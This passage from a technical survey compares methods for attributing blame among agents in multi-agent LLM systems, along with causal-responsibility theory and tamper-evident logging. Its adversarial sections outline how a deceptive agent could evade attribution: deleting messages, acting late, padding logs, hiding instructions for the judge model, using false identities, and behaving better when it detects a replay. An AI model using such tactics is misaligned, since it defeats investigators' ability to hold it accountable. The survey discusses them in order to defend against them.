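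The evidence that the models already have the answer is weaker than it looks, because labelled logs were used to train the probe and choose the attention heads, while the prompted model was given none. A probe could therefore learn patterns specific to the benchmark, such as where in a log mistakes tend to occur. Chen and colleagues found that decisive errors in Magentic-One runs cluster near the start, so a rule based on position would help with those runs but mislead elsewhere. A probe also gives only a number for each step, and an accused agent's operator could reasonably ask for a reason.

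A judge's reasons can be unreliable too. *Verifying the Verifiers* describes AutoTriage, in which a judge investigates whether the agent or a defect in the task caused a failure. The best version, which used GPT-5.2 Codex and could run code in an isolated environment, reached what the paper calls near-human agreement, with a kappa of 0.833, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Weaker models too often blamed the task and gave plausible defences of the agent.

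### Following an error through the log

Liao and colleagues think that judges confuse the decisive error with its consequences, because a late step that repeats an earlier mistake looks just as wrong as the mistake itself. Their method, EMFA, uses a language model to reconstruct how the error spread:

1. The method derives from the task what a successful answer would need. It then finds the step near the end where the failure became visible, usually the wrong final answer.
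2. It turns the log into a graph that connects each step that produced some information with the later steps that used it.
3. It follows these connections back from the visible failure to collect the steps that could have contributed. Going through them again in order of time, it marks where an error entered, spread, changed or was put right. It also looks for loops in which agents keep trying the same thing without progress.
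4. It selects at most two suspects from the trail of errors and two from the loops.
5. It asks the language model whether repairing each suspect step would have saved the task, and names the most convincing candidate.

The last stage relies on the model's opinion about what would have happened, and Lu and colleagues found such opinions unreliable when models had to imagine a team without one of its agents. The stage also includes rules about responsibility. For example, an agent that only passes on an error counts as a carrier and is not blamed unless it adds a new error, substantially changes the old one or makes an important decision of its own.

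Liao and colleagues compared EMFA with earlier methods on all of Who&When, without giving any method the correct answers. GraphTracer is a language model trained for failure attribution, and CHIEF ranks suspects with a causal graph. Some of the figures for earlier methods come from the papers that introduced those methods.

| Method | Agent, 126 shorter logs | Step, 126 shorter logs | Agent, 58 longer logs | Step, 58 longer logs |
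|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| Reading the whole log at once | 59.5% | 15.9% | 48.3% | 5.2% |
| GraphTracer | 67.4% | 44.4% | 69.7% | 28.0% |
| CHIEF | 68.8% | 45.6% | 72.4% | 29.3% |
| EMFA | 66.7% | 50.0% | 74.1% | 32.8% |

Structured methods clearly beat a single reading by the older judge, but the order among the best three is much less certain. In the longer logs, EMFA leads CHIEF by two logs out of 58. EMFA's scores also depend on the language model it uses. The table shows the results with GPT-4o. With each of three other models, EMFA found about 40% of steps in the shorter logs, below CHIEF's score.

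Even at its best, EMFA named the wrong agent in a third of the shorter logs and a quarter of the longer ones. A wrong name wastes some of a developer's time, but anyone who used the same output to accuse an agent would accuse the wrong one just as often.

### Estimating each step's influence

A related method scores steps by how much correcting them would have improved the result. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DCFA*, first have a language model build a graph of dependencies and propose a decisive error. A second model then writes a corrected version of every step. To score step i, the method joins the corrected steps up to i to the original steps after i, has the model predict the final answer, and measures how close it is to the correct one. The influence of step i is

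ΔS(i) = S(i) − S(i − 1)

where S(i) is the similarity to the correct answer once the first i steps are correct. Starting from the proposed error, the method searches the graph in both directions for neighbours with positive influence, then chooses among them.

In one log, a team had to find the missing character in a piece of code. The web-browsing agent returned incomplete definitions at step 8, and the orchestrator passed them on at step 9. At step 12, an assistant made up a solution based on them. DCFA named the assistant as the culprit because correcting step 12 had the largest effect. Correcting either of the earlier steps would have helped but not fully solved the problem.

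Averaged over six language models, DCFA found 44.8% of the steps at fault in the shorter logs and 20.7% in the longer ones. ECHO, the best of the other methods on average in the same test, found 32.3% and 16.7%. These methods were given the correct answer to the task, so their scores can't be compared with EMFA's. DCFA took about 300 seconds per log, compared with 15 seconds for a single reading.

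Because the method corrects the steps in order, a step's influence depends on its place in the log. For the three reviewers, correcting R1's approval leaves two approvals, so the payment still goes through. Correcting R2's as well stops the payment, so R2 receives the entire influence score and R1 and R3 receive none. The Shapley value avoids this by averaging over every order. Correcting the steps in order also requires a correct outcome to compare against. An investigator has one for a fraudulent payment, but may not when sellers and buyers disagree about what a fair price would have been.

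### Looking for anomalies

Other methods look for steps that don't fit the rest of the log. StepFinder is a small neural network that needs no language model to reason about the case. An embedding model first converts the text and the agent's name at each step into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The network reads these in both directions and compares every step with every other, giving more weight to steps by the same or similar agents. It then calculates

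score(t) = ℓ(t) + β × Δ(t) − γ × (t − 1)/(T − 1)

for each step t in a log of T steps. Here ℓ(t) is the network's own estimate that the step is wrong. Δ(t) measures how abruptly the conversation changed at that step, and the last term lowers the score of later steps, because early mistakes often cause later ones. β and γ set the weight of these two adjustments. Zhu and colleagues trained the network on about 4,200 failed logs, many of which a language model had written by inventing new mistakes for existing tasks.

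Without being given the correct answers, StepFinder identified the decisive step in 29.6% of the shorter logs and 23.0% of the longer ones. It took 0.61 seconds per shorter log, compared with 2.92 seconds for the fastest language-model judge. It may be more useful for shortlisting steps, since its top three included the decisive one in 60% of the shorter logs and 30% of the longer ones.

Zhu and colleagues also removed parts of the score to see what each contributed. In the shorter logs, removing the measure of abrupt change lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points, while removing the preference for early steps lowered it by 2.7. In the longer logs, the losses were 3.5 and 2.9 points respectively. The measure of abrupt change therefore helped only a little at best, and in the shorter logs it added almost nothing to the network's analysis of the text.

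Graph-based detectors add information about who interacted with whom. *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) connects each step to the next and each agent to the one that acts after it. Its network treats the context before and after a step differently, because the earlier context helps show whether the step was wrong and the later context shows its effects. It combines each agent's steps into a profile and estimates the probability that the agent was at fault.

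On new logs from the collection it was trained on, ASCon identified the right agent in 81.0% of cases and the right step in 63.3%. When Jiang and colleagues applied it to Who&When without further training, the figures dropped to 45.7% and 20.1%. The accuracy of StepFinder, which they trained on the same collection as ASCon, dropped from 75.2% to 42.9% for agents and from 52.7% to 19.0% for steps. Such detectors may have learned what mistakes look like only in certain systems, which would make them little help in investigating agents that nobody has studied before.

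ASCon's scores can still be a useful hint for another model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro found 22.3% of the faulty steps in Who&When by itself, and 43.5% when Jiang and colleagues added ASCon's scores to its prompt. The two apparently make different mistakes, so ASCon can narrow DeepSeek's search.

Even with a good detector, an anomaly is poor evidence of guilt. Suppose one agent in 100 is compromised, and a detector flags 90% of compromised agents and 5% of honest ones. It will flag about 5.5 honest agents for every compromised one it flags, so only about 15% of flagged agents are compromised.

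The flagged agents may also be unusual without being guilty. If R1 and R2 approve a fraudulent payment and R3 objects, R3's message is the sharpest change in the conversation. A dishonest reviewer that always approves the same supplier looks regular. The graph doesn't remove this problem, because an orchestrator is connected to nearly everything that happens, whether or not it did anything wrong.

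### When an adversary has written part of the log

All these benchmarks consist of failed tasks in which the agents were trying to succeed or in which researchers had introduced errors. None includes an agent that lies to mislead an investigator, or a log edited to shift the blame. Their scores therefore don't measure how the methods would perform against an adversary, though the way the methods work suggests where they would fail.

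An intact log can still reveal the culprit when it contains a lie. In the earlier case, R1 falsely tells R2 that it has confirmed the supplier's bank details by phone, R2 and R3 approve the payment, and R1 votes to refuse. If R2 would have refused after an honest message, R1's false statement is the earliest decisive error, and a perfect judge would name R1. A complete record would help an actual judge by showing that R1 never made a call. But correcting R3's approval would also have stopped the payment, and a method that reports only the earliest error leaves out R3.

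If R1's operator deletes the message before handing over the log, the earliest decisive error on record is R2's approval. EMFA would be vulnerable to the same deletion. It could use the message to trace the false information back to R1 and treat R2 as a carrier, but once the message is gone, the information appears to begin with R2. R2 is then blamed even though it was deceived, and a better judge working from the same log would blame it more reliably.

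An adversary that knows the method can also prepare for it during the task. Against StepFinder, it could act late, when the formula lowers its score, and approach the harmful step gradually to avoid an abrupt change. It could fill the log with harmless exchanges, since longer logs are harder to judge. It could also hide instructions for the judge in an ordinary message, because a language model reading the log may follow them. How often these tactics would succeed has to be tested directly, because accuracy on honest mistakes doesn't measure it.

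Logs with several culprits are harder to judge, even when no agent hides anything. In Who&When and TraceElephant, the answer key for each log names one culprit and one step, so a judge that identified only one of two colluding agents could receive full marks. Aegis-Bench, which Jiang and colleagues also used, allows several faulty agents per log, although a program generated the faults. ASCon identified the faulty agents there well, with an F1 score of 86.5%, a measure that penalises both missed culprits and false accusations. When it also had to say which of 14 kinds of mistake each agent had made, its score fell to 31.8%.

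Every log in the single-culprit benchmarks has a culprit, so a judge never gets credit for answering that nobody was at fault. This matters for innocent agents because judges sometimes name a culprit in a blameless accident. Wang and colleagues say their method should assist human analysts and warn that it is not an "automated mechanism for judgment or accountability".

Researchers could measure some of these weaknesses with existing logs. They could take logs in which the judge identifies the culprit correctly, delete or rewrite one of the culprit's messages in each, and count how often the judge then accuses another agent. They could also give the judge logs of successful tasks, and of failures caused by a broken tool, and count how often it accuses an agent when it should accuse none.

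## Can a theory of actual causation handle shared blame?

Courts often ask whether an act was a but-for cause of a harm, meaning that the harm would not have happened without it. This test is a yes-or-no version of the leave-one-out score and has the same weakness. Two approvals were enough for the fraudulent payment to go through, so none of the three reviewers' approvals is a but-for cause.

Theories of actual causation try to define what caused one particular event, rather than what generally causes events of that kind. Two of the problems they address are overdetermination, as in the reviewers' case, and preemption, in which one cause takes effect before a second one can. Suppose agents A and B each order a transfer that would empty the same account. A's order arrives first, so B's fails for lack of funds. If A had sent nothing, B's order would have emptied the account, so under the but-for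 test, A did not cause the loss, even though A took the money. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) discusses the same structure with two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock breaks it a moment before Billy's would have.

Omissions cause a different problem. Suppose a supervising agent should have stopped A's transfer but did nothing, and no other order was waiting. The but-for test correctly identifies both A's order and the supervisor's silence as causes, so a method that names a single culprit has to leave one out. An investigator may also overlook the silence, because logs don't record messages that nobody sent. But every other agent that could have stopped the transfer is also a but-for cause, even if it had nothing to do with the account. *AUDITA* therefore counts a missing message as an event only if some agent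 had a duty to send it.

### The Halpern–Pearl definition

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition starts from a structural causal model, which lists the relevant variables and gives an equation for how each depends on the others. Background conditions, called the context, set the starting values. For the two transfers, let S_A and S_B be 1 if A and B send their orders, T_A and T_B be 1 if the transfers go through, and E be 1 if the account ends up empty. The equations are

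T_A = S_A

T_B = 1 if S_B = 1 and T_A = 0, otherwise 0

E = 1 if T_A = 1 or T_B = 1, otherwise 0

To intervene on a variable, the investigator replaces its equation with a chosen value and works out the rest again. Halpern's modified definition, from 2015, applies to a set of events X = x and an outcome φ in a model M with context u. The events are an actual cause of the outcome if they meet three conditions:

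1. X = x and φ both happened.
2. There are other values x′ and a set of variables W, whose actual values were w, such that (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ. In words, the outcome would not have happened if X had been different and the variables in W had stayed as they were.
3. No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

For the transfers, the investigator changes S_A to 0 and holds T_B at its actual value of 0, since B's transfer did not go through. The account then stays full, so A's order is a cause. B's order makes no difference whichever variables the investigator holds at their actual values, so it is not a cause.

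In the case of the three reviewers, changing one approval doesn't stop the payment, but changing any two does. Each pair of approvals is therefore an actual cause, and each approval is part of two such causes. All three approvals together are not a cause, because they fail the third condition. Under this definition, every reviewer is involved and no single reviewer is picked out.

Earlier versions of the definition could identify false causes because they let the investigator set other variables to values they never had. In Halpern's example, one person loads a gun for a second, who doesn't fire it, and a third shoots a prisoner with another gun. The original definition counted loading the unused gun as a cause of the death, because it would have mattered if the second person had fired and the third had not. The same reasoning would blame an agent for a theft because it had supplied a password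 that nobody used.

Lawyers have a related test, called NESS, which an act passes if it was a necessary element of a sufficient set. R1 passes because its approval and R2's were together sufficient for the payment, and R2's alone was not. R2 and R3 pass by the same reasoning. *AUDITA* includes a proof that its own test, which combines the modified definition with a check that each act took effect, agrees with NESS whenever the model is monotone, meaning that an additional harmful act never prevents the harm.

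### Degree of responsibility

Every voter in an 11–0 election is involved in the result in the same sense as every voter on the winning side in a 6–5 election, although a single vote mattered much more in the second. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, express the difference as a degree of responsibility:

degree = 1/(k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the agent pivotal, and an agent that is not a cause scores 0. In the 6–5 election, each winning voter is already pivotal and scores 1. In the 11–0 election, five others would have to switch first, so each voter scores 1/6.

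In the three-reviewer case, one other approval must become a refusal to make R1 pivotal, so k is 1 and each reviewer's degree is 1/2. In total, two approvals must change to stop the payment. The table compares this score with the leave-one-out and Shapley scores for different numbers of required approvals, when all three reviewers approve and the loss is 1. Each figure is one reviewer's score.

| Approvals needed | Leave-one-out score | Shapley value | Degree of responsibility |
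|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1/3 | 1 |

The leave-one-out score measures how much of the loss the reviewer could have prevented alone. The Shapley value is the reviewer's share when the whole loss must be divided, and it stays at 1/3 because the three reviewers are always interchangeable. The degree of responsibility measures how close the reviewer was to being able to prevent the loss alone. An insurer dividing a bill would need the Shapley value or another sharing rule. An investigator who wants to know who was involved, and how replaceable each agent was, would learn more from the degree of responsibility.

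The degrees in the three rows add up to 1, 1.5 and 3, so a degree of 1/2 doesn't mean responsibility for half of the loss. A degree also doesn't measure how much weight an agent had. In an example from *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), one voter controls 1,000 votes and another controls one, and both support the winner. If the large voter could have split its votes, the small voter still has a degree of 1/2, because an even split would have made the small voter's vote decisive.

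Like the Shapley value, the degree is vulnerable to false identities. If seven names approve a payment that needs two approvals, each name scores 1/6, because five others would have to refuse before it became pivotal. A fraudster that adds four names to the three-member panel therefore reduces its own degree from 1/2 to 1/6. In this case, the honest reviewers' degrees also fall, so the fraudster doesn't shift blame onto them as it could under the Shapley value.

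### Responsibility and what the agent knew

The degree of responsibility is the same for a careful reviewer fooled by a forgery and for one that never opened the file. Chockler and Halpern also define a degree of blame, which averages the degree of responsibility over the situations the agent considered possible before it acted. In their example, a firing squad has ten members, and only one rifle is loaded, but nobody knows which. The person with the loaded rifle has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

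Suppose R3 checked every document and reasonably concluded that the chance of fraud was 1%. If it expected the other two to approve, its degree of blame is 0.01 × 1/2 = 0.005. R2 didn't open the file and also assumed a 1% chance of fraud, so its score is the same. But if the file would have shown R2 that the chance was 90%, and the investigator uses the beliefs R2 should have had, the score rises to 0.45. Chockler and Halpern note that a lawyer might argue for this substitution. To make it, the investigator must decide what a reviewer had a duty to check, which the causal model doesn't specify.

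### Who chooses the model

Both scores assume that the parties agree on the model. In one of Halpern's examples, lightning strikes a dry forest just as an arsonist drops a match, and either would have been enough to burn it down. If the model has one variable each for the lightning, the match and the fire, the two events together are the cause. Suppose someone adds a variable for "a match was dropped and there was no lightning" and says that the fire starts if there is lightning or if this new variable is 1. The two models predict a fire in the same situations. But in the second model, the investigator can hold the new variable at its actual value of 0. The lightning alone is then a cause, and the arsonist's dropping the match is no longer part of one.

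Halpern regards this as a feature, because whoever adds the variable has chosen to care only about whether lightning was responsible. That is reasonable for a scientist choosing what to study. But in a dispute, the operator of an accused agent could propose the model that removes that agent from the list of causes, and no experiment would refute it, because it makes the same predictions.

Leaving variables out of the model can also change which agents count as causes. If the model of the two transfers records only who sent an order and whether the account was emptied, nothing distinguishes A from B, and both are part of the cause. To tell them apart, an investigator needs a record of which transfer went through. Even then, A's degree of responsibility depends on which hypothetical situations are allowed. Chockler and Halpern give Suzy, who is in A's position, a degree of 1 if the allowed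 situations include one where Billy throws accurately and yet misses, and 1/2 if that situation is ruled out as unreasonable.

Halpern's example of two polluters raises a related problem. Company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and the fish die. If 80 kilograms are enough to kill them, the modified definition makes only A a cause. Under the older definitions, B is also a cause if A could have dumped some amount between 21 and 79 kilograms, because B's 60 would then have been needed to reach 80. So whether B counts as a cause could depend on the size of A's barrels, which limits the amounts A can dump, even though B did the same thing either way. Halpern suggests using degrees of responsibility and blame in such cases, and notes that B would typically be considered a contributing cause in law.

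### Agents that respond to one another

Holding other events fixed is also risky when those events were responses to the act being judged. In another of Halpern's examples, a bodyguard puts an antidote in a victim's coffee. An assassin who wants the bodyguard to look good then adds poison, but only because the antidote is already there. If the investigator holds the poison fixed and removes the antidote, the victim dies, so the definition counts the bodyguard as a cause of the victim's survival. The victim was never in danger, though, because the assassin would not have added the poison without the antidote.

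Halpern's remedy is to exclude situations that are less normal than what actually happened. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, argue that this doesn't fix every such case. The processes in their title are a standard model of agents that act over several steps, each seeing only part of the situation. The model gives each agent an information state that summarises what it has seen and done and determines how it will act. Their definition of a cause uses these states, so it can take account of why an agent acted as it did. This matters if R1 sees R2's vote before casting its own, because R1 might have voted differently if R2 had refused.

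Triantafyllou and colleagues tested the definitions on the card game Goofspiel. In games with 12 actions, the modified Halpern–Pearl definition usually mishandled at least two actions by their standard, and the but-for test usually mishandled at least three. Correcting this flaw and a second one changed the agents' degrees of responsibility, with a maximum total change of between 50% and 112% depending on the scoring method. Because the researchers set the standard themselves, these figures measure how much the definitions disagree and do not prove that the new one is right.

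They also found a way for an agent to manipulate its degree. An agent that sends two harmful orders, either of which would have been enough, scores 1/2 if each order counts as a separate change. With only one order, it would have scored 1. The scoring methods they propose prevent an agent from lowering its degree by increasing the number of its own actions that must change. But these methods work only if the investigator knows that the same agent took those actions, which a false identity would hide.

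Other researchers model the agents as players in a game. *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems* (2025) connects the modified definition to games in which coalitions choose strategies. Mu and Najib (2026) add chance in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*. In their model, all the agents move at once, and their moves set the probabilities of what happens next. They base responsibility on what would have happened if an agent had acted differently, and aim to give each agent a fair numerical share.

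In such games, an agent may have been able to prevent a harm without knowing how. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) gives the example of two players who each secretly choose heads or tails. One chooses heads and the other tails. Either could have prevented this result by choosing differently, but neither knew the other's choice. The paper therefore separates responsibility for causing a result from responsibility for not using a strategy that would have prevented it. According to *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021), a player can be causally responsible in this game-theoretic sense and still have a Chockler–Halpern degree of 0. An agent blamed under one definition could therefore appeal to the other, even if nobody disputes the facts.

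### Rerunning the episode

Few agent systems come with a set of equations, so researchers usually change a step in a recorded episode and see what follows. Some only reason about what would follow. For example, CHIEF, the causal-graph method that Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) introduced in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, assigns no blame for an error that a later step corrected, but it does not rerun the agents to test this judgement.

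*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests hypotheses about faulty steps in teams where an orchestrator directs the other agents. A language model first divides the failed run into attempts, each beginning with a new plan, and proposes a faulty step in each one. It then rewrites the orchestrator's plan or instruction at that step. The system restores the state saved just before the step and runs the task from there three times for each change. A hypothesis counts as validated if at least two of the three runs succeed, and as refuted if the agents carried out the change in at least two runs but made little or no progress.

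| Failed web-research tasks | Attempts tested | Validated | Partly validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 72 | 15.3% | 4.2% | 13.9% | 66.7% |
| GAIA, all levels | 99 | 16.2% | 5.1% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
| GAIA, easiest level | 63 | 34.9% | 12.7% | 23.8% | 28.6% |

Refuting a hypothesis can clear an agent that was wrongly blamed. In one case, the judge had decided that the web-browsing agent failed because it couldn't find a data file, although it had already opened the file. Replaying the run with an instruction to open the file changed nothing, which refuted the judge's explanation.

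Most of the inconclusive results on the harder tasks occurred because the agents did not carry out the new instruction. One browsing agent couldn't jump to the bottom of a page because it had no tool for that. After Ma and colleagues added the tool and improved the handling of PDF files, three previously inconclusive tasks succeeded. The important cause in those cases was a missing capability, but using a method that must name a faulty step would have meant blaming an agent.

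Ma and colleagues also found that several changes could rescue the same failed task, so looking for one decisive step is often a mistake. When they reviewed 29 of the human-labelled logs in Who&When, they considered the labels uncertain in 14. In one of these, the orchestrator told the browsing agent to click on a control that didn't exist, and the browsing agent clicked on something unrelated instead of reporting the problem. Both agents made mistakes, but the label could name only one agent.

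*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to single agents. For each step, a language model proposes up to three small corrections. The step's causal responsibility score is 1 if any correction turns the failure into a success, and 0 otherwise. Across tasks in mathematics, programming, question answering and medical browsing, the corrections repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs, or 42.7%.

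The figure is weaker evidence about causes than it appears. For the question-answering and browsing tasks, Bonagiri and colleagues had a language model predict whether the corrected run would succeed instead of rerunning it. They checked 30 of these repairs by hand for each set of tasks and confirmed 90.9% and 86.2% of them. The model proposing corrections also saw the right answer. On the hard question-answering set, the method repaired 21.9% of failures, but withholding the answer lowered that rate by 21 percentage points.

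A method can also repair a run without identifying what went wrong. In the programming tasks, a simpler method that let the model rewrite its program repaired 80.3% of failures, compared with 41.2% for CausalFlow, but its larger changes make it harder to tell which step was at fault. Even a small correction can rescue a run by making up for another agent's mistake. If all three reviewers approve a fraudulent payment, correcting any single approval doesn't stop the payment, so every approval scores 0.

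### Drawing the step again

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) lets the same model choose again at a given step, rather than replacing the step with a correct one. The method continues the run many times and measures how often the bad outcome recurs. In Shah's example, a customer's message contains hidden instructions to issue a refund. The support agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. The agent had already made the decision before the step that issued the refund, though someone reading the log might blame that later step.

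Choosing again at an early step means choosing again at every later step too, so even an irrelevant early step can appear to affect the outcome. Shah therefore identifies the latest step at which a new choice still has a statistically clear effect, called the point of commitment. In the refund example, this is the decision. If three careless reviewers vote in turn without seeing one another's votes, the point of commitment is the second approval, so here too the order of the votes determines who gets the blame.

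For failures with joint causes, Shah also estimates Shapley values. In a simulated run that failed only if two particular steps both went wrong, those steps scored 0.44 and 0.45, and the third scored about 0. The total was 0.909, close to the true value of 0.91. Shah validated both estimates only on simulated runs with known causes. This is a good check of the calculation, but it doesn't show how well the method works on real agents.

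Letting the same agent choose again has the same weakness as COMA. An agent that always approves its accomplice's invoices will approve them again in every replay, so its choice appears to have no effect. Shah's software can also force a particular action, such as a refusal, which avoids the problem if someone has decided what the agent should have done.

The survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) groups Shah's method and CausalFlow with C3 and ErrorProbe. C3 replays alternative messages in teams of cooperating agents. ErrorProbe works backwards from a visible failure and checks each suspect step by running tools or the environment. All four measure how a step affects whether the agent completed its task. In a fraud, the agent may have completed its task, so an investigator has to measure how the step affected the harm instead.

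### Whether a replay can be trusted

To replay a run, an investigator needs a record of the system's state as well as the messages. Ma and colleagues couldn't use the published failure logs because they recorded too little of that state, so they ran the tasks again and saved a checkpoint at each step. An investigator can't do that after a fraud. Real tools also have lasting effects, such as moving money, whereas Shah's demonstrations used imitation tools.

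Even with the full state, a language model may not repeat its earlier output. Services that run models for many users at once can give different outputs for the same input, because rounding varies slightly with how they group requests. Shah therefore reports how often a replay reproduces the recorded actions. A model running alone on a local machine with a fixed random seed reproduced them exactly.

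But an exact replay of what happened doesn't settle what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. Suppose R2 approves half of all invoices of a certain kind, whether R1 lies about them or tells the truth. In one model of R2, a hidden coin flip decides the vote, whatever R1 says. In another, heads means "approve" after a lie and "refuse" after the truth, and tails means the reverse. No amount of data on R2's behaviour can distinguish these models. R1 lied and R2 approved, so under the first model R2 would have approved anyway, while under the second R1's lie made the difference. To deal with this, Triantafyllou and colleagues choose a class of models that rules out some counterintuitive answers, and they acknowledge that the choice can significantly affect who counts as a cause.

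Large cases also take a lot of computation. An investigator searching for causes among 20 two-valued events may have to consider changing each event, holding it fixed or leaving it to respond, which gives about 3.5 billion combinations. Halpern proves that deciding whether even a single event is a cause is NP-complete. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (2023) uses Monte Carlo tree search, which samples promising combinations instead of trying them all and so can miss a cause. Once someone proposes a set of events and says what to hold fixed, anyone with the model can quickly check whether changing those events would have prevented the harm. It is harder to rule out every smaller set, but without that check an accuser could include an agent unnecessarily.

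None of the three replay experiments included an agent that tried to recognise a replay and behave better during it. Investigators couldn't detect such an agent by checking how often replays reproduce recorded actions, because it could repeat its recorded actions when nothing had changed and refuse the payment only when it noticed an altered vote. The agent can't mislead an investigator who runs the original model with its original random seed and gives it exactly the input it would have received, but a simulated tool or a wrong date could reveal the test.

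## How can agents be held to a record they cannot alter?

An investigator who reads or replays a log has to trust whoever kept it. If R1's operator deletes the message in which R1 lied to R2, even an investigator who reads the remaining log perfectly will blame R2. Cryptography can let others prove that something is missing, though it can't stop the operator from deleting the message.

A record that agents cannot alter matters most in decentralised systems, where the participants hold the log in fragments, as *Authenticated Append-only Skip Lists* explains. An accused participant may hold the fragment that would settle the case.

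### What signatures, hashes and public logs prove

A digital signature uses two keys, one that the signer keeps private and one that the signer publishes. The signer uses the private key to compute a number from a message, and anyone can check that number with the public key. If R1 signs "I have confirmed the bank details by phone", the signature proves that someone with R1's private key signed exactly those words. It doesn't prove when they did so or what else they signed.

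A hash chain fixes the order of the entries in a log. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly find two texts with the same one. In a chain, each entry's fingerprint also covers the fingerprint before it. Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007), in *PeerReview*, define the fingerprint of entry k as

h_k = H(h_(k−1) || s_k || t_k || H(c_k))

Here H is the hash function, s_k is the entry's sequence number, t_k is its type, c_k is its content, and || means joining the pieces. If R1's operator deletes entry 5, every later fingerprint changes. The operator could recompute them all, so the chain protects the log only once somebody else holds a signed copy of a recent fingerprint. That copy commits the operator to every entry up to that fingerprint, but the operator can still change anything added since.

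To check an early entry in a chain of a million, an investigator has to recompute every link after it. A Merkle tree makes this faster by hashing the entries in pairs, then hashing the resulting fingerprints in pairs, and so on until a single fingerprint, the root, covers the whole log. Proving that an entry belongs to the log takes three other fingerprints if the log has eight entries, and 20 if it has a million. Koisser and Sadeghi (2023), in *Accountability of Things*, built such a tree around timestamps to keep storage constant for large numbers of smart devices, although their scheme relies on a trusted third party.

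An operator could still show one history to an investigator and another to a customer. A public append-only log exposes this because its keeper publishes each new root where everyone can compare it, and anyone can check that the new log contains the old one unchanged. Readers then know that they all have the same entries in the same order and that nobody has removed any since publication.

None of these tools can prove that a message was true. They also can't prove that the log covers everything R1 did, because R1 can act without recording it. A partial remedy is for the other party to every exchange to keep a record too.

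### Witnesses that replay the log

PeerReview does this for networks of computers, called nodes, whose owners may not trust one another. When node A sends a message to node B, the system works as follows:

1. A enters the message in its log and sends it with a signed fingerprint of that entry.
2. B checks the signature, logs the message and returns a signed fingerprint of its own entry. Each node now has proof that the other recorded the exchange.
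3. Each node passes the fingerprint it received to the other node's witnesses, a group of nodes with the job of checking on it.
4. The witnesses request the log entries that the fingerprints cover and check that they form one unbroken chain.
5. The witnesses feed the logged inputs into a reference copy of the node's software and compare its outputs with those in the log.

Step 4 catches a node that keeps more than one log. For example, a server with 10 units of storage could grant 8 to one client and 5 to another, and keep a separate log for each. Each log would look correct on its own, but the witnesses have fingerprints from both, and no single chain can contain all of those fingerprints.

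If a node doesn't respond, the others can only suspect it, because a slow network can delay an honest node's reply. The suspicion ends when the node answers.

PeerReview guarantees that no correct node ever exposes another correct node as faulty, and that any suspicion of a correct node eventually ends. It also guarantees that when a node breaks the protocol in a way that affects a correct node, the correct nodes will eventually expose or permanently suspect a faulty node that was involved, though it may be an accomplice rather than the node that started the trouble. In an example from Haeberlen and colleagues, node C requests storage from node B without first releasing the storage it already has. Node A sees only B's reply, which looks correct, so A can't expose C unless B shares what it knows.

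These guarantees require every node to have a key tied to a unique identity, since otherwise an exposed node could return under another name. Messages must eventually arrive, and a node's software must always produce the same output from the same input. For each node, the node or at least one of its witnesses must be honest.

The last assumption can require many witnesses and heavy message traffic. In a network of 1,000 nodes of which up to a tenth are faulty, every node needs 100 witnesses to be certain of having an honest one. By Haeberlen and colleagues' formula, nine randomly chosen witnesses per node are enough if the owners accept a one-in-a-million chance that some node has only faulty witnesses. In the strict version, which guarantees an honest witness, message traffic grows with the square of the number of nodes, which limits it to networks of hundreds. *TNIC* (2025) describes a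 version of PeerReview that reduces this traffic by using trusted network hardware to attest to each message.

Language models can produce different outputs from the same input, so *AUDITA* records the random seed and a hash of the model. It traces this idea to CSAR, an earlier system that logged random choices. But even a perfect replay shows only whether the agent ran the software it was supposed to. If R1 is a language model that approved a forged invoice, the reference copy will approve it too, and the witnesses will find nothing wrong.

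### Four nodes and two decisions

Agreement protocols give investigators stronger evidence. They let a group of nodes settle on one value even if some nodes lie, and many blockchains use them to decide which payments took place. With 3t + 1 nodes, such a protocol can tolerate t dishonest ones, and a decision needs signed votes from 2t + 1 nodes. For example, a group of four can tolerate one dishonest node and needs three signed votes.

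Suppose one honest node receives a decision of "paid", signed by N1, N2 and N3, while another receives "not paid", signed by N2, N3 and N4. Any two groups of three drawn from four nodes share at least 3 + 3 − 4 = 2 members. An honest node votes only once per round, so if both decisions come from the same round, N2 and N3 have contradicted themselves. The two sets of signatures prove this, so nobody has to trust a witness. Sheng, Wang and colleagues (2020) show in *BFT Protocol Forensics* that with 3t + 1 nodes the two groups share at least t + 1 signers.

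Decisions from different rounds are harder to judge, because an honest node may have a good reason to change its vote. In the PBFT protocol, a node that has voted to finalise "paid" is locked on that value. It can switch only if the leader of a later round presents signed reports showing that three nodes are not locked on "paid". To reverse the decision, N2 and N3 would have to sign false reports that leave out their lock on "paid". An investigator can then compare the signatures on the original decision with those on the reports, and will again find at least two nodes that signed both.

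The investigator needs the reports from the first round in which the new value gained enough support, because honest nodes can legitimately switch after that. One honest node that kept these reports can supply them.

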